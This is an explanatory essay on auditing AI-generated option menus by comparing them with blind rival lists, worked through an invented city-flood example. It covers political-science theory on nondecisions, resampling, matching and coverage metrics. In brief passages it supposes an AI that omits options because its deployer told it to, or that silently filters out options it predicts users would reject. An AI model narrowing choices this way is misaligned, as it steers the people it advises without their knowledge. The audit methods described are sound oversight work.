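# Finding the options an AI system leaves out by comparing independently generated lists

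## What does it mean for an AI system to leave an option off the menu?

When an organisation asks an AI system what it could do about a problem, the system usually answers with a list of options, called the option set or menu, and the organisation usually chooses from it. The people choosing can judge the options they see but have no comparable way to judge what is missing. One way to check for missing options is to have other sources, such as different AI models or human experts, write their own lists for the same decision without seeing the original, and then look for options that appear only on the new lists. The system that wrote the original list is called the audited system, and each independently written list is called a rival set.

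Suppose the council of a city that floods asks an AI system for ways to reduce flood damage. The system lists four options: raise the levee along the river, enlarge the storm drains, install pumps, and set up a flood-warning service. The council debates the costs, hears the public and votes for the levee. The system never mentioned a fifth option, buying out the owners of the lowest-lying houses and leaving the land empty.

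The minutes don't show whether leaving buyouts off the list affected the outcome. They record a vote among four options, which shows at most that the council preferred the levee to the drains, the pumps and the warning service, not where buyouts would have ranked. The omission changed the result if buyouts would have won and made no difference if they would have lost badly, but the minutes would be the same in either case. Formally, if M is the menu and c(M) is what the council picks from it, the effect of leaving out an option x is the difference between c(M) and c(M ∪ {x}), the choice from the same menu with x added. The council chose only from M, so c(M ∪ {x}) is unknown.

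A longer record does not help much. Suppose the council has followed the system's advice every year for a decade. The system may have influenced the council, but the record would look the same if the system had only proposed whatever councils tend to approve. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, illustrated it with a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority already likes. All of the bills pass, but this does not show that the president has power over Congress.

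### Agenda control and nondecisions

The idea that whoever writes the list holds a kind of power is much older than AI. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, wrote that the "definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He reasoned that a set of alternatives determines what people fight about, and so who is on which side. Schattschneider (1960), in *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of his book *The Semi-Sovereign People*, drew this as a circle cut by different lines. The people inside the circle stay the same, but each line splits them differently and produces a different majority.

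The flood menu is a fairly good example of this. A choice between a levee and pumps is mostly a dispute about cost and engineering, and most residents can leave it to the engineers. Adding buyouts to the list creates a different dispute in the same city, between homeowners near the river and taxpayers uphill, over whose homes would be bought out. Schattschneider also observed that one conclusive way to check a conflict is to provide no arena for it. A council that considers only the four options on its list provides no arena for a conflict over a fifth.

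Bachrach and Baratz turned this into a criticism of how their colleagues studied power. Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) had examined contested decisions in New Haven and found that different groups prevailed on different issues, which supported the "pluralist" view that no single elite ran the city. A year later, as Stone recounted in *Peter Bachrach and Morton S. Baratz. 1962. "Two Faces of Power"* (2006), Bachrach and Baratz attacked Dahl's treatment of power and offered a position that was neither pluralist nor elitist. They argued that researchers who look only at decisions miss whatever keeps some matters from coming up for decision. They called this nondecision-making, the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures.

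A nondecision in this sense occurs when the grievance never becomes an issue. This differs from a decision to do nothing. If the council votes down buyouts, or votes to postpone the question, it has made a decision and the minutes will record it. Bachrach and Baratz took their example from a study of a small town under the name Springdale. Nobody had ruled against the school administrators there, who had real grievances, but they kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few people in leading posts were professionals like themselves.

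Bachrach and Baratz's account applies only partly to an AI system. By their definitions, the flood system exercises no power over the council, because power requires a conflict of values and compliance out of fear of a sanction, and the system threatens nobody. Manipulation is closer, since the person who complies does not recognise the source or the nature of the demand, but Bachrach and Baratz describe the manipulator as seeking to disguise it, and an omission may involve no such aim. The mechanism still applies, since something narrowed the options before the decision and those who decided did not notice. Bachrach and Baratz did not insist on intent for this, and allowed that Springdale's leaders might sustain the bias "indirectly and unconsciously".

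### The objection that nobody can observe a non-event

The pluralists replied, reasonably, that a nondecision is by definition something that did not happen, so researchers lack the kind of evidence a decision leaves, such as proposals, speeches and votes. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, pointed out that nobody, including the inventors of the concept, had yet done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. He blamed the concept itself, because it called for data that are hard or impossible to obtain, and he thought even the obtainable data gave no basis for sensible conclusions. In *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"*, Wolfinger counted Frederick Frey as agreeing that the research procedures Bachrach and Baratz had proposed were unsatisfactory, although Frey had said in *Comment* that he did not mean his essay as another salvo in the quarrel between elitists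 and pluralists.

Counting omissions also requires a rule for which absences qualify. The council failed to consider buyouts, but it also failed to consider floating houses, a canal, and any number of other things. Without a rule, critics can list as many omissions as they can imagine, and a critic who dislikes the levee will choose the ones that support the case against it.

Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the observability objection in 1963. They conceded that nobody can see a nondecision, but argued that a researcher can see the latent issue and the biases that suppress it, and can therefore study the process that produces nondecisions. This seems right as a general defence, but it relies heavily on the researcher's judgment about which silences conceal a grievance. In Springdale there were administrators to interview, but in many cases the researcher has only a conviction that people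 ought to have been complaining.

A rival list gives a better answer, at least for menus. If a second source answers the same flood question without seeing the first list and writes down "buy out the lowest-lying houses", anyone can compare the two lists and see that the first omits buyouts. Because the auditor did not have to think of the option, they have less room to pick convenient gaps. The counting problem also shrinks, because the candidates are limited to the finite number of options that other sources proposed.

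The pluralist could fairly object that the auditor still has discretion, only now over which rivals to pick instead of which omissions. An auditor who recruits three wetland ecologists will find that the menu neglects wetlands. This is a real weakness, but the auditor can publish the choice of rivals before anyone sees a list, and a sceptic can repeat the exercise with different ones. Neither was possible when a researcher relied on a private sense of what a town was not talking about.

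### Menus, rival sets and candidate exclusions

Let M be the audited menu, and let R be the union of the rival sets R₁, R₂ and so on. The candidate exclusions are R − M, the options that appear in at least one rival set but not in M.

Suppose that in the flood case the lists came out as follows:

- M = {levee, drains, pumps, warning service}
- R₁ (from another AI model) = {levee, drains, buyouts, restored wetlands}
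- R₂ (from a panel of engineers) = {levee, pumps, buyouts, upstream dam}

R contains six options. Three are also in M, and the other three (buyouts, restored wetlands and the upstream dam) are the candidate exclusions. The reverse difference, M − R, contains the warning service, which the audited system offered and neither rival did. This difference is also worth reporting because a system that misses options its rivals found can still contribute some of its own.

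The options in R − M are only candidates for what the menu left out. The council wants to know U − M, where U is the set of all options that are feasible for this city and relevant to its problem, but almost nobody ever has U. R − M is a substitute for U − M, and it can be wrong in two ways. It may include options that are not in U, such as a dam that would have to stand on land in another county where the city has no right to build. It also misses every feasible option that no rival thought of either, such as raising the existing houses on stilts. Three candidates could therefore mean that the menu lacks one good option or ten.

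An AI system can give different answers to the same question, so a single menu may lack buyouts by chance. A candidate therefore counts as a confirmed exclusion only if it is feasible and relevant and the audited system still does not offer it when asked repeatedly. The notation also assumes that someone has already decided whether "voluntary property acquisition" on one list and "buyouts" on another are the same option, and that decision is harder than it sounds.

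### Four kinds of absence

Even a confirmed difference between two lists does not reveal how it arose. At least four different histories can leave buyouts off the numbered list that the council reads:

- The system never generated the option. Nothing it produced on the way to its answer mentioned buyouts.
- The system generated the option and then dropped it, perhaps drafting seven ideas and keeping four.
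- The system named the option and advised against it, for instance in a sentence under the list warning that buyouts are slow and unpopular.
- The system filtered the option out correctly, because this city cannot do it.

Advice against an option is the easiest case. A council member who reads a sentence advising against buyouts can still ask for a study of them, so buyouts belong in M, even though they are not recommended. An auditor who copies only the numbered items will wrongly report buyouts as omitted.

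A rival list is equally consistent with an option that never came up and one that the system dropped, so telling them apart from the outside is much harder and takes tests on the audited system itself. The distinction matters for what anyone should do about the omission. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, similarly complained that the original concept failed to distinguish nondecisions that somebody brings about by covert control from those that follow from a general mobilisation of bias, Schattschneider's phrase for the way any organisation favours some conflicts over others. An AI system might omit buyouts because its training text about floods is mostly about levees, or because the company that deployed it sells pumps and instructed it to keep to engineering works. The council would see the same four items in both cases, but only in the second has somebody used the list to get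 their way.

Correct filtering, which leaves out infeasible options, is often harmless. A system that omits the dam on another county's land saves the council some time. But "infeasible" can mean that physics, the law or the stated budget rules an option out, or that the system predicts the council would never vote for it. A system that drops buyouts because of such a prediction is doing what Springdale's school administrators did when they kept their grievances to themselves, and the council never learns that there was anything to reject. It therefore seems best for an auditor to count an option as infeasible only when it breaches a limit that the city has stated or that someone can check, and to leave the council to judge whether an option is too unpopular.

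Omission is not a fault in itself. A list of four hundred flood measures would be useless, and a menu is helpful largely because someone has cut it down. Schattschneider made the same point about politics, where there are always far more potential conflicts than any system could take up, and the function of institutions is to select among them. An omission matters when the missing option could plausibly have changed the choice. Even then, calling it an exercise of power requires a further explanation of who or what excluded the option.

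### How omission differs from bad ranking

Suppose now that the council already knows about buyouts and asks the system to choose among buyouts, the levee and the pumps. The system recommends the levee. It may have considered buyouts and ranked them lower, or it may never have considered them. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives a formal model that makes this distinction precise. The paper, by two economists, is purely theoretical and doesn't test actual AI systems.

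In the model, a user gives an adviser a menu of options, S. The adviser forms its own reading of the menu, I(S), and recommends the element of I(S) it ranks highest. I(S) may leave out options that are in S and may include options that are not. For example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation from the economics literature and gets one from a political science journal, because the adviser interpreted "economics literature" too broadly. The user sees only the recommendation, not I(S).

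When an adviser recommends the levee from a menu of levee, pumps and buyouts, there are two possible explanations, and the recommendation alone can't show which is right. The adviser may have considered only the levee and pumps, even though it would rank buyouts above both, which is omission. Or it may have considered all three options and ranked buyouts last, which is bad ranking if the city's interests favour buyouts.

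Several recommendations can sometimes show whether an adviser overlooked an option or considered and rejected it. This requires the adviser's readings to be monotonic, meaning that if one menu is contained in another, the adviser's reading of the smaller is contained in its reading of the larger. Suppose the council asks the same adviser to choose between pumps and buyouts only. If it now recommends buyouts, they were in its reading of the small menu and so, by monotonicity, in its reading of the large one. The adviser therefore considered buyouts the first time and still preferred the levee, so the council knows that it disagrees with the adviser about merits. If the adviser recommends pumps instead, both explanations remain possible.

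If a monotonic adviser overlooks buyouts in the large menu, it must also overlook them when they are the only item on the menu, so it will answer a question about buyouts alone by recommending something else. Kops and Tsakas prove that a monotonic adviser overlooks nothing if it is also "grounded", meaning that its reading of a menu includes only options on that menu. Its reading of every menu is then the menu itself.

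Monotonicity may be too strong an assumption, however. An adviser might consider buyouts when someone asks about them directly but overlook them in a longer list. Kops and Tsakas also treat this case, keeping a version of groundedness and dropping monotonicity, and they find that nothing can then be inferred from the recommendations about the adviser's preferences. Any ranking fits the record if the adviser noticed only the option it recommended each time, so the council can't distinguish omission from bad ranking, however many questions it asks. The model is also deterministic, and Kops and Tsakas leave advisers whose answers vary from one occasion to the next for later work.

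A council that sees buyouts at the bottom of a list can disagree with the ranking and pick them anyway, but it can't do that if the list leaves them out. In the model, the user has S, so she can notice when a recommendation ignores something she asked about. The flood council started without an S because it asked the system to write the menu, and it has nothing to compare that menu with until somebody else writes one.

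## How is such an audit carried out, step by step?

An audit compares the AI system's list of options with a second, independently generated list, and the auditor has to make several decisions before anyone writes that second list. Most of the steps come from audits of AI recommendations, where the options are restaurants or laptops, and from usability research, where analysts have argued since the 1990s about when two reports describe the same fault.

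### Fixing the question and the rules

The auditor first writes down the exact question, its constraints and the maximum number of options per list. For the flooding city, this might be: "What could the city do over the next ten years, within its own limits and for no more than $60 million, to reduce flood damage? List up to fifteen options." Every source receives the same wording. If only the engineers were told the budget, some of the differences between their list and the AI system's would come from that information.

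The length limit matters because a menu of eight options must miss at least four of the options on a list of twelve. With a shared limit of fifteen, the lists may still differ in length, but a system that stopped at eight had room for more.

At this stage the auditor also decides which options will count as the same and which as infeasible, since anyone who sees the lists first can pick the rules that give the result they want. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) is an audit of the cafés, restaurants and bars that four AI assistants recommend in two areas of Bali. Pitenin froze 96 queries and published the analysis plan before collecting the main data. He used a pilot of 544 runs to shape the queries and excluded it from the confirmatory statistics. These commitments matter more than usual because Norly, which sells AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, funded and conducted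 the study.

### Asking the audited system again

M is the one menu the council read. The auditor then asks the system the same question many more times to find out which options M left out only by chance. Each repeat needs a new session with no memory of the previous one. For this reason, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked each of their 2,070 questions in a fresh chat in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*.

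Answers to the same question can vary widely by chance. Pitenin measured the overlap between two answers with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items the lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of five that share two items score 2/8, or 0.25. When he sent an identical query to the same assistant again, the average score was between 0.22 and 0.45, depending on the assistant. Rewording the query without changing its meaning lowered the overlap further for all four assistants, from 0.40 to 0.19 in one case and by only 0.01 in another. The auditor should therefore repeat the question in several wordings. A question about floods has far fewer plausible answers than one about cafés in Bali, so lists of flood options probably vary less, but this is a guess that resampling would have to test.

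Rienecker and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tested three models in March 2025 and reported that rankings of laptop brands correlated above 0.95 across five repetitions. But their rankings pooled the answers to 207 questions, while the council gets a single answer. A system can have very stable favourites overall even if any single answer leaves several of them out.

An auditor needs more repeats to catch options that the system names less often. If the system names an option with probability p each time, and the answers are independent, the chance that it is absent from all n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. An option that the system names a tenth of the time has a 35% chance of never appearing in ten answers and a 4% chance of never appearing in thirty. Thirty answers without buyouts make it unlikely that the system names them more than about one time in ten, but they can't show that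 it never would. If the thirty are spread evenly over five wordings, each wording gets only six tries, so the audit could still miss an option that only one wording brings out.

Rewording the prompt must not change the decision being asked about. Rienecker and colleagues also varied the user, from budget-conscious to health-conscious, which suits a study of whether brand preferences persist. In the flood audit, asking on behalf of a poorer city would change which options are feasible, so those answers would belong in a separate audit.

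### Collecting the rival lists blind

The people and models who write the rival lists should not see M, the audited menu. Someone who has read M may copy from it, or may avoid its contents to be useful. Either way, the overlap between the lists reflects their reaction to M. Panel members should also write their own lists before talking to each other. An AI rival with web search needs an extra check because M may already be online, for example on a council's website.

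Even when lists are made independently, their makers need the same background material. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to ensure this by having AI agents write research proposals from a collection of papers that stopped at the end of 2025, then comparing the proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. The human researchers could still draw on events of 2026 that the agents never saw, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. In the flood case, engineers who live in the city may know that a certain low bridge traps debris. If replacing the bridge appears only on their list, the council has still learned of an option it lacked, but the auditor should record that the system had no access to that information.

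### Turning answers into lists

An AI system's answer is usually prose with a list in it, so the auditor has to extract the options. Pitenin used an AI model to do this and to label each venue as recommended, mentioned neutrally or advised against. Without the last label, an extractor either drops a rejected option or counts it as a recommendation.

To check the extraction, a second model labelled a sample of 95 runs without seeing the first one's output, and a person settled the 40 runs where the two disagreed. Of the mentions the extractor had recorded, 97.6% were right (its precision), and it had found 99.1% of those it should have recorded (its recall). Even with a recall of 99.1% per option, a list of eight options has about a 7% chance of losing at least one. Pitenin also used a stricter measure, the share of answers extracted entirely correctly, which was 84.0% at first and 91.5% after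 he fixed some classes of error.

If the extractor drops an option from a rival set, the audit misses a candidate, but if it drops one from M, the audit reports an omission that never happened, so a person should read the audited menu in full. Rienecker and colleagues ran their extraction five times and kept the five recommendations with the most votes. Voting corrects random errors, but not a phrase that the model misreads every time. Keeping only five items also suits a study of favourites better than a study of omissions, since a sixth recommendation would look like an omission.

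### Deciding when two options are the same

Matching is the step most likely to produce a false result. Policy options have only descriptions, so they are harder to match than the restaurants in Pitenin's study, which have names. Even there, about a fifth of the mentions at first matched nothing in his register of venues, and 38% of those turned out to be registered venues under another name, such as a nickname or an old brand. An early error in the matching software had also reversed one of the study's findings.

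When usability researchers watch people use a product and list the difficulties, different analysts produce surprisingly different lists. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together the evaluators detected 93 problems. Only 20% were found by all four, and 46% were found by only one evaluator. Hertzum and Jacobsen's review, *The evaluator effect*, found that average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. It is therefore quite normal for an option to appear on only one list, and this alone is little evidence about the quality of a list that lacks it.

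Some of this disagreement depends on how finely the analyst divides the problems. In *Usability problem reports for comparative studies*, Vermeeren, Attema and colleagues compared reports from three laboratories that had tested the same oven control panel. When they sorted the difficulties into 63 detailed problems, pairs of laboratories agreed on an average of 31% of them. Agreement rose to 58% when they sorted the same reports into 35 broad categories.

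They preferred the detailed version, for a reason that also applies to options. Some users turned the oven's rotary knob to stop the cooking, some pressed it to stop the cooking, and some pressed it to choose from a menu. All three are problems with the knob, but they probably have different causes and need different redesigns. Counting them as one problem would create false agreement.

The flood lists raise the same difficulty. "Buy out flood-prone houses" and "buy out the houses on two streets" describe the same action at different sizes. A sensible rule is to ask what the council could do with the menu in front of it. If the menu includes buyouts of flood-prone houses, a councillor can propose starting with two streets, so the menu covers the smaller option. A menu that includes only the two streets doesn't cover a citywide programme, because the council hasn't been shown that option.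 Each option should also be specific enough to adopt or reject. "Make property less exposed to floods" would cover almost everything on every list, but the council could not vote on it as it stands.

Other reasonable rules would give different groupings, and there may be no correct one. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and match the resulting problems, first alone and then in teams, while ten experts matched the same problems independently. Overall agreement between evaluators was similar whoever did the matching, but individuals, teams and experts "fundamentally disagree" about which problems are similar. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), the same researchers gave 52 novices one set of descriptions and four matching techniques. The techniques produced different groups and different numbers of unmatched problems.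 Two audits of the same menu could therefore report the same number of omissions but count different options as missing, so the auditor should publish the matches as well as the count.

Clearer descriptions remove some of the difficulty of matching entries. In *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports*, Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson argued that existing matching procedures lacked rigour and proposed a structured report format. An auditor can similarly rewrite each option in a fixed form that gives the action, who takes it, where, and on what scale. If two entries agree on the action but differ on the scale, the auditor can then record that difference instead of only marking whether they match.

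Zhong and colleagues used this idea in *IdeaTaste*. They summarised each research idea under five headings (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and plan) and had an AI judge compare two ideas heading by heading. Each heading then received the weight −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match a similar paper under that heading. The weight is 0 if all of them match and 3 if an eighth do. Every option on the flood lists aims to reduce flood damage, so agreement on that aim should have a weight of 0. In *IdeaTaste*, the AI proposals matched human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans, so a judge that accepted a shared aim as a match would have greatly overstated the agreement.

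### Software, AI judges and human coders

Matching items with embeddings takes the least work. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the auditor chooses how close two texts must be to count as the same. Results shift with that choice. *Mark-Evaluate* (Mordido and Meinel, 2020) estimated the size of a collection of sentences from such distances, and its results shifted in this way.

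A low similarity score is also ambiguous. *Robusto-2* (2026), a benchmark that compares people with AI models on questions about driving, found low scores both for answers to different questions and for opposite answers to the same question. In an audit, if one list recommends buyouts and another warns against them, both name the option, but a low score would make it look absent from the second list. *Robusto-2* replaced the similarity score with an AI judge that first decides whether the answers are about the same thing and then whether they agree. The auditor needs the first decision to match options and the second to apply the advised-against label.

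Unlike a similarity score, an AI judge can follow a written rule about actions and scale. Its likely errors are treating two options as the same because they share a purpose, and applying the rule differently when the wording changes. The auditor can test for the second error by swapping the order of the two options or rephrasing them. Checking every pair takes many comparisons when the lists are long, so Zhong and colleagues had their judge compare each idea only with its five nearest neighbours. This method would miss a true match outside those five. An audit with a few dozen options doesn't need this shortcut.

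Human coders understand the decision better, but they misread things and their standards drift. When the oven laboratories analysed their own sessions a second time, 102 moments of difficulty were counted as appearing in only one of a laboratory's two reports. Vermeeren and colleagues could trace the reason for 45. Ten of those were actually in both reports, but the person comparing them had misread one, usually by misjudging whether a sentence stated a problem or just narrated what the user did. A coder in a flood audit would make the same mistake by reading a suggestion, such as "some cities have bought out houses", as background.

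Having coders work together doesn't clearly solve this. In *Novice Evaluators' Behavior when Consolidating Usability Problems Individually or Collaboratively*, Hvannberg and Law followed eight novices and found that they merged and discarded more items in pairs than alone, and felt more confident afterwards. The comparison is not quite fair, because individuals were removing duplicates from their own notes while pairs were combining two people's lists, which would contain more duplicates. But greater confidence is not evidence of greater accuracy. It seems better to have two people match items separately, keep both versions, and then discuss the differences.

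For an audit of this size, an AI judge can first match the options across the lists, and two people can then check every match and every option left unmatched. Neither the judge nor the two people should know which list is being audited, because someone who knows and expects the system to fail can easily count one option as two without noticing.

### Screening and sorting the candidates

Once the lists are matched, people who still don't know where each option came from screen the options against the limits in the original question. They screen M as well as the rival sets, because an audited system can also propose impossible options. For example, they would remove the engineers' upstream dam as infeasible because it would stand outside the city limits, and the rival AI model's subsidised flood insurance as irrelevant because it pays owners after a flood without reducing the damage. They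 keep an option even if the council might dislike it or nobody knows its cost, but they should note when the cost is unknown.

After screening, the audited menu (M) has 8 options, the rival AI model's list (A) has 10, and the engineer panel's list (P) has 12. The options and numbers in this example are invented.

| Lists that contain the option | Number | Options |
|---|---|---|
| M, A and P | 3 | raise the levee; dig basins to hold storm water; dredge the river |
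| M and A only | 3 | enlarge the storm drains; lay permeable paving; require raised floors in new houses |
| M and P only | 1 | install pumps |
| M only | 1 | set up a flood-warning service |
| A and P only | 2 | buy out the lowest-lying houses; ban new building on the flood plain |
| A only | 2 | restore wetlands; buy removable flood barriers |
| P only | 6 | move the levee back from the river; dig a bypass channel; fit backflow valves to house sewers; flood-proof the hospital; move the electricity substation to higher ground; replace the low bridge |
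| Total | 18 | |

The last three groups hold the ten candidate exclusions. The auditor looks for each one in the thirty further answers from the audited system. Three of them, the building ban, the wetlands and the backflow valves, appear there. The system can propose these, and the council missed them because of the particular answer it got. The auditor should report how often each appeared, since missing an option that is in twenty of the thirty answers was bad luck, while an option that is in only one was close to an omission.

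The system mentions the bypass channel in some of the thirty answers, but only to advise against it as too expensive. The channel was missing from the council's own menu, but the system did not withhold it from everyone who asked, so this is a dispute about the channel's merits. The remaining six appear in none of the answers and are the confirmed exclusions: buyouts, removable barriers, the levee set further back, the hospital, the substation and the bridge.

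A coarser matching rule would lower the totals. If a coder treats moving the levee back as a version of raising it, and the building ban as a version of the rule on raised floors, the 18 options fall to 16, the ten candidates to eight, and the six confirmed exclusions to five. Buyouts stay on the list under both rules, so the council can rely on that result more than on the exact count. The levee finding is less reliable because it depends on whether moving a levee and raising one are different decisions. They probably are, since moving a levee takes land and raising it mostly doesn't.

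### Reporting the errors

A single accuracy figure for the matching would mislead the council. The three lists produce 8 × 10 + 8 × 12 + 10 × 12 = 296 pairs, and only 15 are matches. Software that called every pair different would be right 95% of the time, yet it would report all 22 entries on the rival lists as missing from M. The auditor should therefore report separately how many true matches the procedure missed, which creates false omissions, and how many different options it merged, which hides real omissions. The sample for this check has to contain plenty of matches and near-matches. Pitenin similarly checked 100 matched names, deliberately including more of the doubtful ones, then reweighted the result to get an overall accuracy of about 98 to 99%.

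A small check can also miss a substantial error rate. Rienecker and colleagues had a person review fifteen questions per topic and found complete agreement with the extracted lists after merging equivalent names. Fifteen matches out of fifteen are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 18% for a given topic.

The auditor should also publish the original wording of every option, with a link to the answer it came from and the reason for each match or removal. Vermeeren and colleagues could not explain 57 of their 102 apparently unique difficulties, mostly because the laboratories' first reports did not fully record what the users had done and sometimes omitted which user or task was involved. If the flood audit keeps its records, a councillor who doubts that the system left out buyouts can check all thirty answers for them.

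## How are coverage and novelty measured?

Once an auditor has matched and screened the options, the simplest measures are ratios of counts. Coverage is the share of a reference list that a menu contains. If the reference list for the flood audit is the three lists pooled, it has 18 options. The audited menu M contains 8 of them, so its coverage is 44%.

That figure depends heavily on the rivals. M's eight options are always in the pool, so adding a rival can only lower the percentage or leave it unchanged. Suppose a third rival adds six options that the city could carry out but that would do very little, such as painting high-water marks on lamp posts or giving every household a bucket. M's coverage falls to 8/24, or 33%, although its menu is the same and the six added options aren't worth having. Padding M's own menu raises its coverage. If M had included the lamp posts itself, and there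 were no third rival, its coverage would have risen to 9/19, or 47%.

Leaving M out of the reference list removes the reward for padding. The two rivals name 17 different options, and M contains 7 of them (41%). Splitting this figure by how many rivals named each option also helps. M contains three of the five options that both rivals named, and four of the twelve that only one rival named. If a rival's list is padded, the filler will mostly be among the twelve, so a low score on the five is more worrying, unless the rivals are so similar that they also produce the same bad options.

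None of these figures measures what share of all good options M contains. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) presents a benchmark with the same limit. The benchmark counts the distinct useful results a model produces over several attempts. One of its tasks uses 302 medical cases, each with a fixed, human-written list of diagnoses. A plausible diagnosis outside the list earns no credit, so Le Bronnec and Yokota call absolute coverage "reference-relative". An auditor can compare two systems against the same list, but can't compare 44% in one city with 60% in another, because those percentages are based on different lists.

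Coverage also depends on how many answers the auditor counts. In four of the benchmark's five tasks, the model configuration that led after one attempt no longer led after all five to twenty attempts. In the flood audit, M alone covers 44% of the pool, which measures what the council saw, since it read only one answer. The system's thirty further answers include four more of the options, among them the bypass channel it advised against, so coverage of what the system can propose is 12/18, or 67%.

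Le Bronnec and Yokota take each number of answers between one and thirty and compute the share of possible sets of that size, drawn from the thirty, that contain a given result. An option that appears in three of the thirty answers is in 43% of the possible sets of five, so a councillor who asked five times would more likely than not miss it.

### Overlap and novelty

M and the rival AI model's list (A) share 6 of their 12 distinct options, a Jaccard index of 0.50. M and the engineers' list (P) share 4 of 16, or 0.25. Swapping the two lists leaves the index unchanged, so it can't show which one is missing options. Unequal lengths also cap the index, so a list of eight options and a list of twelve can't score above 0.67 even if the longer one contains everything on the shorter.

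A score of 0.50 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Pitenin's restaurant assistants overlapped with their own repeated answers by less than 0.50. If the flood system varies as much, its own next answer would be at least as far from M as A is. The auditor should therefore compute the same index between M and each of the thirty repeats.

Novelty is the share of a list's options that appear on no other list. It is 1/8 for M (the warning service), 2/10 for A and 6/12 for P (the engineers). The engineers scored much higher than the two AI systems, but they were the only human source. A second panel would probably have named some of their six unique options, which would have lowered the first panel's novelty without any change in its list.

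Novelty also misses options that the system left out but both rival lists include. Both A and P include buyouts, so buyouts don't count towards either list's novelty. An auditor who looked only for novel options would find the removable barriers and the hospital but miss buyouts, which two sources listed independently.

### Grouping and weighting the options

Eighteen options can be variations on a few ideas. One reasonable grouping of the flood options has five categories: work on the river itself (5 options), drainage and storm water (5), protecting buildings (5), keeping homes off the flood plain (2) and warning people (1). Coverage of categories is the share of these in which a menu has at least one option. M has two options for the river, four for drainage, one for buildings and one for warnings, but none for keeping homes off the flood plain, so it covers four of the five categories.

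A and P also score four out of five, but they lack a warning service, while M lacks any way to keep homes out of the water's path. Because all three lists get the same score, the auditor should name the category each list is missing. The score also depends on how the options are grouped. If buyouts and the building ban had gone into a broad category called "housing and buildings", M would have covered every category.

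Category coverage counts M's one building measure as much as its four drainage measures. The effective number of categories also accounts for how evenly the options are spread. If pᵢ is the share of a list's options in category i, the Shannon entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the effective number is exp(H). It equals the number of categories when the options are spread evenly, and falls towards one as they concentrate in a single category. M's shares are 2/8, 4/8, 1/8 and 1/8, so H = 1.21 and the effective number is about 3.4.

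| Measure | M | A | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Coverage of the pooled list | 44% | 56% | 67% |
| Novelty | 13% | 20% | 50% |
| Categories covered | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Effective number of categories | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

A higher effective number does not always mean a better menu. If M dropped the pumps and the permeable paving, its remaining options would be more evenly spread and its score would rise from 3.4 to 3.8. If it instead added restored wetlands, a fifth drainage option, the score would fall to 3.2.

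The same formula works on individual options when the auditor knows how often the system names each one. Suppose the auditor asks thirty times for a single recommendation and gets the levee 24 times, the drains three times and the pumps three times. The system has named three options, but their effective number is 1.9. Small samples tend to make this figure too low because they miss rare answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared entropy estimates from small samples with a more detailed estimate from a hundred answers, and found that the usual formula underestimated entropy at typical sample sizes such as ten.

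### Diversity scores

Sorting options into categories requires a yes-or-no judgement about whether two options belong together. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) uses degrees of similarity instead. The auditor gives each pair of the n options a similarity between 0 and 1, enters these in an n × n table K, and finds the eigenvalues λ of K/n, which sum to one. The Vendi Score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). It equals n if the options have nothing in common and 1 if they are all the same.

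Suppose a menu contains raising the levee, moving the levee back and buyouts. If the two levee options have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0 to buyouts, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the score is 2.75. The two levee options count as somewhat less than two ideas, which seems about right. But the score uses only the options on the menu, so it would be 2.75 however many further options the rivals had found.

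The Vendi Score can also fall when items move further apart. In an example from *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024), moving one of three points further from the other two lowered the score from 1.941 to 1.916. The paper argues that a sound measure should rise when items move apart, penalise duplicates and change smoothly, and none of the existing measures it reviews does all three. The average distance between pairs, a very common measure, handles duplicates badly. Sixteen points piled up in the four corners of a square scored 0.91, while sixteen points spread across the square scored 0.71. On that measure, four extreme proposals repeated four times each could score higher than sixteen different ones.

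Two later proposals, *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) and *PLDiv* (2026), offer measures that do rise when items move apart. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 older and current measures tracked the number of categories, the balance between them and the distance between them. No measure responded to only one of these. The researchers advised against average pairwise distance and found Graph Entropy the best overall, followed by the Vendi Score. But their collections had 10,000 items each, so the ranking may not hold for a menu of eight options. For lists this short, the table of categories is probably more useful to a council than any of these scores.

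*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts the distinct answers a model gives when asked the same question ten times. Two answers are distinct if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A trained classifier makes that judgement, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs. The flood auditor has already removed duplicates, so a count like this for M is just the length of the list, 8.

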